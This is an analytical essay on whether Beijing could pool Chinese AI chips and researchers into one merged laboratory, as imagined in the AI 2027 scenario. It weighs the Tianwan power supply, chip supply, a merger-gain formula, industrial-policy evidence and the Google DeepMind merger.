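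### What "Day 0" adaptation involves

Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Biren were among the chipmakers that supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B from its release day in November 2026, a practice the industry calls "Day 0" adaptation. The chipmakers adapted the model to run on each brand separately, so no Cambricon chip had to exchange results with a Huawei chip. The adaptation therefore doesn't show that different brands can work together as a common pool. The model's name also suggests that it has only 9 billion parameters, which a single modern chip can hold.

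Each chipmaker still had to adjust the model's basic operations, its use of memory and the way it divides the work. In Global Times, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute says the recent wave of such adaptations helps with running models, but training very large ones is more demanding. The adaptations make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. They might also let a merged laboratory run its models on almost any Chinese chip it was given.

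The newspaper also cites Z.ai as an example of companies increasingly training on domestic chips. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3-Flash ran entirely on 100,000 of them during an unannounced trial and processed 62 trillion tokens. That sounds like a model answering users, which the chips could do in many small independent groups.

### Work that can stay apart

Much of the work of building a model doesn't have to happen in a single cluster. Chips in one city can generate practice problems and solutions for a model training in another, and researchers can test ideas on a few hundred chips anywhere. The sites only have to exchange finished results. At 100 Gbit/s, sending the 35 trillion tokens that trained LongCat would take about three hours, at four bytes each. Sending a new copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 160 seconds, so a central site could send one every hour and use less than 5% of the link.

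This also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Cunningham writes that most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which independent copies of the model can do on separate machines. He also estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute a new model requires. Some of the rest goes to large experiments that also need good clusters, but most of it could probably run on weaker or more distant chips.

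AI 2027 makes the same assumption when its companies divide work among their campuses. Dividing the work is technically the easiest part of the fictional merger, because the companies could use their existing data centres and ordinary fibre. Software from SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can already assign separate jobs to chips from different makers, and the national computing network is meant to do something similar for paying customers.

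Chinese companies already divide work this way. ByteDance and Tencent said by 2025 that they planned to run models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. A merged laboratory could do this on a larger scale, using Chinese chips at all its sites to generate data and serve customers and reserving the best Nvidia clusters for training one model. The size of its largest training run would then depend on its biggest uniform cluster, unless it moved chips between sites or used low-communication training on a scale that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

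## Gathering chips and researchers at one secured site

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government gathers its scattered chips in a secure zone at Tianwan, created in mid-2026. By February 2027 the zone holds 2 million H100e and draws 2 gigawatts. In reality, China could supply the electricity and buildings fairly quickly, though probably not in eight months. Finding enough chips and moving the researchers would be much harder.

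### Tianwan's electricity

Tianwan is a working nuclear plant at Lianyungang, on Jiangsu's northern coast. Enerdata's *1.2 GW Tianwan-7 nuclear reactor enters commissioning stage (China)* lists the first six reactors at about 1 GW each. The operator planned to start unit 7 in 2026 and unit 8 in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Key commissioning tests completed at Tianwan 7*. With all eight running, the plant will have 9 GW of capacity, generate more than 70 terawatt-hours a year and be the largest nuclear plant in the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as the largest in mid-2026, which is slightly early.

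A data centre that drew 2 GW all year would use 17.5 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the finished plant's output. Beijing could probably get this power more easily than it could get a private laboratory's staff, because state-owned groups own the plant. The national nuclear company holds half, and a Jiangsu group holds a fifth. But the existing reactors already supply other customers, so the province would have to replace any power the zone took.

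The 2 GW solar project on the tidal flats beside the plant probably could not power the zone by itself. SMM's *CNNC Begins Grid Connection for 2 GW Tidal Flat PV Project* (2026) gives its expected output as about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 0.25 GW.

The known additions to the site are reactors and solar panels. There is no known sign of a large AI data centre there, and one drawing 2 GW would need cooling equipment that satellites could easily see.

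### Horinger and other large sites

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of a large Chinese AI site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its computers use 170 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's November report, explains the method. Epoch AI's researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the site's power use and number of chips. They checked the power estimate against the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). Most of the chips are Ascend 910Cs, of which there are about 105,000.

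| Site | Date | Compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, first building | June 2025 | 19,000 H100e | 42 MW |
| Horinger, three buildings | August 2026 | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW |
| Horinger, projected | Early 2028 | 141,000 H100e | 351 MW |
| Huawei's campus at Wuhu, projected | December 2027 | 151,000 H100e | Not stated |
| Fictional zone at Tianwan | February 2027 | 2 million H100e | 2 GW |

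The fictional zone is about 25 times the size of Horinger in August 2026 and would be larger than any site in the United States at that time. Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which therefore has roughly 1.2 million H100e.

Horinger also casts doubt on the zone's power figure, because its computers use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, twice what AI 2027 assumes. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* supports this with a figure of almost 600 kilowatts for a Huawei system of 384 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per H100e. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that this system uses 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent for the same amount of calculation.

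At Horinger's rate, 2 million H100e would need 4.2 GW, which Tianwan could still supply. The zone's 5 million H100e in August 2027 would need 10.5 GW, more than all eight reactors produce. The scenario's power figures would be about right for a zone full of Nvidia chips.

China as a whole has plenty of electricity, and the government could bring more to the site. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* reports that the larger of the two national grid companies plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan ($590 billion) between 2026 and 2030. Beijing could also choose a site with more room to grow. Forkast describes a DeepSeek project at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, with 1 GW of power, which could run about 480,000 H100e at Horinger's rate. In neighbouring Ningxia, the state utility Datang has opened a 500-megawatt solar plant in a data-centre hub. Zhao, Fan and Han write in *China's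 AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that investors considered it China's first large project to supply green power directly.

### How fast China could build it

Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Two more buildings started up in May and August 2026, and Epoch AI expected a fourth around December. The campus took almost three years to reach 81,000 H100 equivalents.

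Huawei has since become faster. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* reports that Huawei's four-level data centre at Wuhu took about nine months to build, compared with 18 to 24 for similar buildings. Huawei says it can deliver more than 90% of the mechanical and electrical systems preassembled. But Epoch AI estimates that a building at Wuhu takes about 550 days to become fully operational, presumably because installing and testing thousands of machines takes so long. That is somewhat less than the two years Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives for OpenAI's large site at Abilene, Texas.

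A government that started building on empty land in mid-2026 would therefore have its first full halls around the end of 2027. To have them by February 2027, it would have had to start around August 2025, almost a year before the leader in the story changes his mind.

The buildings would be affordable. ChinaTalk puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China, compared with $10 million in the United States, so 2 GW would cost roughly $12 billion. Equipment costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has cost a total of $6.4 billion so far, or about $79,000 per H100e. At that price, the fictional zone would cost about $158 billion, more than three times ByteDance's planned investment for 2026.

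China has already started to put several owners' data centres in one place. Huawei and the three state telecoms carriers will each have their own large data centres on a $37 billion "data island" on former farmland in Wuhu, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. The site is meant to serve users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing faster.

### Finding 2 million H100e

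Chips are the biggest obstacle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives about 1.7 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure without rented chips. Moving every AI chip in China to Tianwan in early 2026 would not have filled the zone.

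New chips come mainly from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the figure at 805,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will produce. Adding the roughly 700,000 H100e of Ascends that ChinaTalk counted earlier gives a total of about 1.6 million H100e. The fictional zone therefore needs more compute than all the Ascends that Huawei is likely to have made by the end of 2026.

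In the scenario, 80% to 90% of new chips go to the zone. If Beijing had really taken 90% of Huawei's output from July 2026 to February 2027, at the year's average rate, it would have collected a little over 500,000 H100e, about a quarter of what the scenario requires. In addition, half of the Ascends made in 2026 are 950PRs, which have slower memory and are better suited to the first stage of answering a user's question than to training.

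Huawei may make less compute in 2027 than in 2026. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100e, so Nvidia's production would have to nearly quadruple before 1% of it matched Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei says a newer training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, but it will also need high-bandwidth memory.

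Some estimates are more favourable to the forecast. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027. Excluding chips rented abroad, about 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027, the total in China would rise from 3.6 million to 6 million. If 90% of that increase went to the zone, it would take roughly a year to reach 2 million H100e, which looks possible around the end of 2027 or in early 2028, but not in February 2027. The August 2027 target of 5 million would require almost all the chips in the country.

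American exports could change this faster than anything Beijing does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centres. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so three million of them would more than fill the zone. But Chinese companies are reportedly allowed to buy less than a tenth of that number, and most of those chips must stay outside mainland China. China can't fill the zone on the scenario's schedule without much looser American rules or far more smuggling than anyone has estimated.

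### Moving the researchers

Most of the researchers a merged project would want are based in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. Tianwan is about 500 kilometres from Hangzhou, 650 from Beijing and more than 1,400 from Shenzhen.

The purpose of moving researchers to the site would be secrecy. They wouldn't need to be near the chips for technical reasons, since companies based in Beijing and Hangzhou already run data centres in Inner Mongolia, and some rent chips in Southeast Asia.

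Beijing has already taken a step toward this by limiting travel. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and by 2026 travel limits also covered leading staff at other private companies. These people can still change employers, start companies and publish papers. A closed site would take away most of that freedom, which would be a much bigger change than another travel rule.

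The project would need to house perhaps a few thousand people, so it could build enough housing in time. Keeping good people would be more difficult. Even the secret chip project in Shenzhen relied partly on retired engineers, although it could offer them a large, rich city. A 28-year-old at Moonshot with shares in the company, and perhaps a partner who works in Beijing, would be harder to persuade.

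Beijing could compel some researchers to work at the site, but it would then have trouble hiring more. Researchers abroad would have a strong reason not to come home, and students in China could avoid the project by choosing a different speciality or a company outside it. Laboratories also attract staff by letting them publish, and people who couldn't put their names on papers for years would find it harder to get another job.

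A closed project would also hurt the rest of the industry, because Chinese laboratories learn a lot from each other's open models and the project could stop releasing them. It might still publish older models after a delay. Beijing's draft export rules may limit releases even without a zone. A comment in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says it is unclear whether interest in such controls comes from worry about unsafe AI or about losing know-how.

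### Security

One site would be easier to guard than a dozen. Fewer people and machines would have access to the model, and staff could work on a network with no outside connection. The project also would not need to send weights and data between cities. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the cables joining OpenBrain's campuses might be vulnerable to eavesdropping, especially at their junctions.

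This protection is worth little while the companies release the weights of their best models for anyone to download, although foreign spies would still have reason to steal training code, data and unreleased models. The zone would become more useful if a Chinese laboratory built a model that Beijing considered too dangerous to release. That may happen soon. ChinaTalk reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in June 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year.

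The main drawback is that an enemy would have to find and disrupt only one place. A fire, a long power cut or an equipment fault that spread through the site could also stop the whole project. A trusted employee who turned against the project might do more damage there than at any one of several laboratories. Managers could limit this damage by dividing staff into compartments, but the researchers would then share fewer ideas, and sharing ideas was one of the reasons for bringing them together. A foreign government might hesitate to attack a building beside the nuclear plant's reactors, but an accident at the plant could force the researchers to leave.

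The project could easily protect the model against loss by keeping copies elsewhere, but it couldn't back up the chips. If the zone held 60% of China's compute, as it does in August 2027, one disaster could set the country's AI back by years.

### A smaller zone

A much smaller secure site would fit the scenario's dates. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, based on the work Chinese chips do, suggests that training and research need only about 128,000 H100e of dedicated capacity. The figure is rough because it depends on guesses about how much training the companies do. A site that size would be a little larger than Horinger was expected to be in December 2026, and with Nvidia chips it would need about 130 megawatts. Beijing could put it in an existing data centre and move a few hundred researchers to a guarded campus nearby.

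The chips gathered at the site would be the ones that Chinese laboratories already train on. Putting them together would make a larger single training run possible, but it wouldn't increase the total number of chips, and some weeks of work would be lost during the move. To get more, Beijing would have to take chips that now serve customers or wait for Huawei to make them.

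## Whether a merger would speed or slow Chinese AI

Even if Beijing could bring the chips and researchers together, a merger would be worthwhile only if the joint laboratory built better frontier models sooner than the separate companies would have. A larger pool of chips would almost certainly speed up development, but probably by only a few months, and the merger itself would also take months. A merger could also slow the wide use of AI, which Chan thinks matters more to Beijing than frontier models.

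### What four laboratories would gain by pooling chips

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months if all doublings count equally. The institute also estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap, which 80,000 Hours likens to having four times as many chips. Four times is two doublings, and half of 13 months is 6.5, so this also gives about 3.25 months per doubling.

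The gain from a merger is then:

months gained = 3.25 × log₂(E × P / L)

P is the pooled compute of the merging laboratories, L is the compute of the largest one before the merger, and E is efficiency, the share of the pool that the merged laboratory can use effectively. Four equal laboratories have a P/L of 4 and gain 6.5 months at perfect efficiency. A cluster of mixed chips can easily lose 40% of its combined speed. At 60% efficiency, the merged laboratory has the equivalent of 2.4 times one member's compute, and the gain falls to 4.1 months. Below 25% efficiency, it would have less usable compute than each member had before the merger.

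The rate of 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute looks reasonable. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings, which at this rate would explain six to seven months of each year's progress. Better algorithms and data would have to explain the rest.

However, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have many more chips than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, and the company with the most chips would gain the least from a merger.

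| Largest laboratory's share of the pool | Gain at full efficiency | Gain at 60% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (four equal laboratories) | 6.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 40% | 4.3 months | 1.9 months |
| 60% | 2.4 months | None |

A start-up would gain much more from joining than these figures suggest, but Beijing presumably cares about the best Chinese model, which the largest lab might have built anyway. But the companies with the most chips don't always have the best models. If DeepSeek's researchers are better than ByteDance's, giving them ByteDance's chips would help more than the table shows.

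### Why the estimate is rough

Distillation complicates the calculation most. If it is worth a fourfold increase in chips and pooling adds another fourfold, the merged laboratory would catch up with the Americans. That is hard to believe, because a laboratory learns less from another company's model as its own model catches up. If distillation instead always recovers half of the gap that compute leaves, merging four equal laboratories would cut the real gap from 6.5 months to 3.25, half the gain that the simple calculation gives. At 60% efficiency, the gain would be only about two months.

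American companies are trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, early evidence from Anthropic suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested this way by 90% to 99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese companies will depend more on their own compute and gain more from pooling it. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the crackdown on distillation and tighter chip limits could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

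*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that distillation is useful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If so, Chinese laboratories are only about seven months behind with a sixteenth of the compute and little help from American models. Each doubling of compute would then add at most about 1.75 months of progress, and pooling four equal laboratories, which is two doublings, would add at most about 3.5 months at full efficiency. Forecasters who think Chinese companies can progress without copying should therefore expect less from a merger.

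A merger couldn't easily pool all Chinese compute. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, staff and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggling, distillation, purchased training material and espionage. A merger would mainly combine the homegrown part. Chips rented abroad, which make up more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counted, would stay outside the pool, as would many chips that are serving customers.

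A merger's effect is also hard to measure in months. Researchers first have to put models that took different tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, describes a statistical method for doing this that estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together. Converting a difference in ability into months then depends on how fast the best models are improving. If progress doubled in speed, the same difference would equal half as many months. The gap between the countries also varies without any merger. By Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. A gain of two to four months would be hard to see in such data.

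A merger would not give China parity with the United States. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each American technology giant has a larger stock of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

### What a merged laboratory could do better

The most obvious benefit of a merger is a larger training run, but most of the pooled computing power would go to other work. When Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, they had to disclose what they spent on computing for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares this spending with the cost of training the models they released about a quarter later, and finds that the training runs made up less than half of it. Much of the rest pays for experiments.

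Rival laboratories probably run many of the same experiments. Google provides a clear example from before it merged its two main AI laboratories. In spring 2022 one of them, DeepMind, released Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. About a week later, Google's other researchers released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about half as much text as Chinchilla. By a standard rough estimate, PaLM took more than four times as much compute to train, but it scored only 69% on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 68% for Chinchilla. Chinese companies may be wasting scarce chips in similar ways.

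The 6.5-month estimate already includes the saving from avoiding duplicate experiments, because it compares one laboratory with another that has four times the chips and runs each experiment once. If anything, the estimate is too high, because Chinese companies publish so much that each already benefits from experiments its rivals ran. A small laboratory therefore progresses as if it had more compute than it owns, so a merger would speed it up less.

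Published ideas take time to spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. In a merged laboratory, researchers could use the method before anyone had finished a model. This would mostly help the trailing teams. The leading team would learn something from the others' failures, but it would have fewer good ideas to gain from them.

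Some methods only show their value on large models. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Laboratories with few chips can't easily test which new ideas become more useful at scale, so a merged laboratory might find improvements that none of its members could have recognised.

A merger might help more by pooling data than by sharing methods. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent start-ups copy American models because they are desperate for good data, while laboratories inside big platforms can use data from the parent company's other businesses. A merger would give DeepSeek's or Moonshot's researchers access to Alibaba's and ByteDance's data on how people work, shop and search, which would be especially useful if distillation became harder.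 However, this data can't completely replace distillation, since Anthropic has accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign so far, with more than 151 million exchanges in three months. Alibaba evidently wanted something its own customers' data lacked, probably long examples of software engineering.

The benefit of putting the best researchers together is less clear. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits how much extra talent can add, because new ideas need testing. Combining four equal laboratories would quadruple both chips and researchers, leaving the compute per researcher unchanged. The merged laboratory could give its best researchers more compute by cutting projects, but its other researchers would then have little to do, and Xiaomi or Meituan could easily hire them.

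### Competition and independent bets

The best evidence on state support and competition in China comes from ordinary industry. In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion, Jing Cai and four other economists studied China's medium and large enterprises from 1998 to 2007. They measured competition with the Lerner index, which is based on how far prices exceed costs, and looked at subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs. State support raised productivity growth when governments gave it to sectors that were already competitive, spread it across many firms in a sector, or favoured younger and more productive firms.

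The findings of Aghion and colleagues suggest that Beijing would do better to support several AI companies than to pick one. But they measured how efficiently factories and other businesses turned inputs into output, which is very different from inventing new AI methods. The firms they studied could also operate at a smaller scale than a frontier laboratory needs. If China had only enough chips for one company to train at the frontier, dividing them among five would leave all five below it.

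Too much competition can also reduce innovation. Aghion and another group of economists found in 2005 that British companies' patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, because very thin profits left little reward for a new idea. Lin's account of price wars and poaching suggests that Chinese AI may be past that point. Going from six serious laboratories to three might therefore increase research. Going to one would end domestic competition, though the national project would still be under pressure to catch up with American laboratories.

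Studies of mergers between research-heavy rivals suggest that a merger could slow Chinese AI. Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale found in 2019 that after drug companies merged, both they and their competitors patented less and spent less on research. However, those companies could profit from dropping overlapping drugs, a motive that a state project wouldn't have.

Separate laboratories also try different approaches. If four laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of making an important discovery in a given year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A merged laboratory following a single plan would need a 59% chance of success to match that.

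In practice the bets are not independent, since Chinese companies read the same papers and often follow the same American recipes. If all four would have tried the same thing, a merger would not reduce the number of different bets. Four teams might also go on making different bets after a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends this for the safety research of a hypothetical American project, because nobody knows which approach will work. Each approach would get its own team, and teams could merge when one direction looked especially promising. A Chinese project could organise the rest of its research the same way, but its director would have to keep giving scarce chips to people he thought were wrong, whereas rival companies with their own investors could pursue those approaches without his permission.

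Epoch AI gives another reason why a merged laboratory might become more cautious. A company with few chips has to look for drastic savings and loses less when a training run fails. DeepSeek made several inventions under this pressure, including a way to compress what a model must keep in memory while reading a long text. Companies planning much larger runs tend to use methods they trust because they would lose more if a run failed. But Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, produced the Transformer, the first reasoning models and the research on how models improve with scale. Having more chips seems to have helped discovery more than scarcity did, so I expect a merged laboratory to lose some efficiency tricks but not its ability to invent.

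### How well the state chooses

A national laboratory's managers would answer to officials, who might keep a weak project alive because a senior leader had praised it, or favour Huawei's chips when Nvidia's would do the job sooner. Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied subsidies to Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018 and found little evidence that the money went to more productive companies or made the recipients more productive afterwards. Many of those subsidies were meant to protect jobs or help poor regions, so the findings are weaker evidence about a project with one technical goal.

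The Big Fund for semiconductors is a closer comparison because its goal was technical and the leadership cared about it. It began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, added roughly 200 billion in 2019, and started a $47 billion third phase in 2024. Two of the companies it backed are clear successes. SMIC learned to make advanced chips without the best foreign machines, and Yangtze Memory became a serious producer of flash memory.

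China's state-led chip effort has also had clear failures. Beijing wanted Chinese production to meet 40% of the country's chip demand by 2020, but the consultancy IC Insights estimated that it met about 16%, even counting foreign-owned factories in China. In 2022 investigators opened corruption cases against the general manager of the state chip fund and several people at the company that managed it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States still makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

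American export controls caused part of that gap, so the fund's managers are not responsible for all of it. Because the fund spread its money over several companies, its record is evidence about officials' judgement, not about mergers. The fund succeeded in work where foreigners had already shown what was possible and long-term funding could pay for years of practice. Training a frontier model is partly like that while China is following the United States, but it would be less so if the merged laboratory caught up and its managers had to choose among untested ideas.

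### What happened when Google merged its laboratories

Google combined its Brain team with DeepMind on 20 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT embarrassed the company. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress. Google DeepMind released its first joint model, Gemini, that December. The largest version reached the public in February 2024, almost eleven months after OpenAI's GPT-4, which it roughly matched. In March 2025, nearly two years after the merger, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes.

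The reorganisation also took much longer than the announcement suggested. Google moved more model builders into the merged laboratory in April 2024 and the Gemini app team that October. It kept releasing new products throughout, so the merger didn't stop the work.

Google's case is the best available precedent for combining two leading AI laboratories, and it supports the view that a merger can succeed. But nobody knows how well the two teams would have done separately. Google was also spending heavily on its own chips during these years, and in 2024 it paid a large sum to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors.

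A merger would be much harder in China than it was for Google Brain and DeepMind. Google already owned both laboratories, its researchers kept valuable shares, and both teams used the same family of chips. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have different owners, software and hardware, and they compete for the same customers. If a merger delayed the next model by four months, the delay would cancel the whole gain that four equal laboratories could expect at 60% efficiency. The delay could be shorter if the companies only pooled chips for one training run.

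### Lessons from the debate on a Western project

American and British researchers have debated a similar question about their own countries. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the Oxford research group Forethought, compares a single project with several. Forethought finds it very unclear which would be better and guesses, with little confidence, that a single project would do more harm than good.

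Several of their points apply directly to China. Pooling compute would speed up a project, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it, and they see no obvious way to tell which effect is larger. They expect a Western merger to push China to speed up and perhaps merge its own laboratories, and a Chinese merger could just as plausibly push the West to do the same. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the United States merges its companies, which eliminates China's advantage. An American merger would pool far more chips than a Chinese one, so China could end up further behind if its own merger prompted an American one.

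Forethought's researchers also reject the claim that rising costs must lead to one project. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. This argument is weaker in China. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Platforms can cover the shortfall with shopping and advertising revenue for some years, but a market that small may support fewer frontier laboratories than the American one. That would be a reason to expect the field to shrink to two or three laboratories, but not to one.

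Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power, making a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. That doesn't bear on speed, and Beijing would weigh it differently. The Party might like to have one laboratory to watch instead of six, but it might also worry about whoever ran it, since Chinese leaders have usually been uneasy with powerful technology founders. Antitrust law, which Forethought counts as a strong barrier in the West, would hardly stop a merger that the Politburo wanted.

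They suggest that a central project could be limited to the first, most expensive stage of training and to safety tests, while private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. This suggestion is more useful to China than the choice between one project and many. In China it would amount to a joint training project, which would capture much of the gain from a bigger run while keeping rivalry in the later stages, where Chinese companies do a lot of their inventing.

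### If AI systems do most of the research

All of these comparisons involve human researchers, who resign, disagree and take months to learn a new employer's systems. AI agents do none of these things. Once they do most of the research, the number of researchers a laboratory has depends mainly on how many chips it can run them on. Four merged laboratories could run all their agents on the best of their four models without relocating staff.

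There are signs that this change has begun. Globaia, summarising a November 2026 assessment by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reports an estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Evidence from China is thinner. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training, which could mean anything from writing a few scripts to running experiments.

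Epoch AI expects AI research to favour companies with more compute, because they can run more copies of better models. It warns that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. In the earlier calculation, pooling compute moves a laboratory forward once, by a few months. But if extra compute also speeds up research, the advantage keeps growing. Suppose the merged laboratory progressed one and a half times as fast as its best member would have alone. It would make up for four months lost to reorganisation after eight months of work, and after two years of work it would be a net eight months ahead.

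The 1.5 is only an illustration, and it could be much lower. Agents need to run experiments to test their ideas, and those experiments would still compete for the same chips. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so four different models from four companies could explore more ideas than one model running four times as many copies. American AI development would be speeding up too, with many more chips, so China could gain from a merger and still fall further behind.

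Beijing might not need a merger to get this benefit. If chips matter much more than people, officials could use their chip approvals to favour whichever laboratory had the best model, and that laboratory would run more agents to do the work of extra researchers.

Timing is a problem in either case, because a four-month delay would lose more capability once progress speeds up than it would now. Leaders would do better to merge the laboratories before agents take over the research, but the gain at that stage is small and uncertain. In AI 2027, they start about a year before then, when the General Secretary is already convinced that AGI is close. A leader who waited for clear proof that AGI was close would be merging the laboratories just as the American ones pulled ahead.
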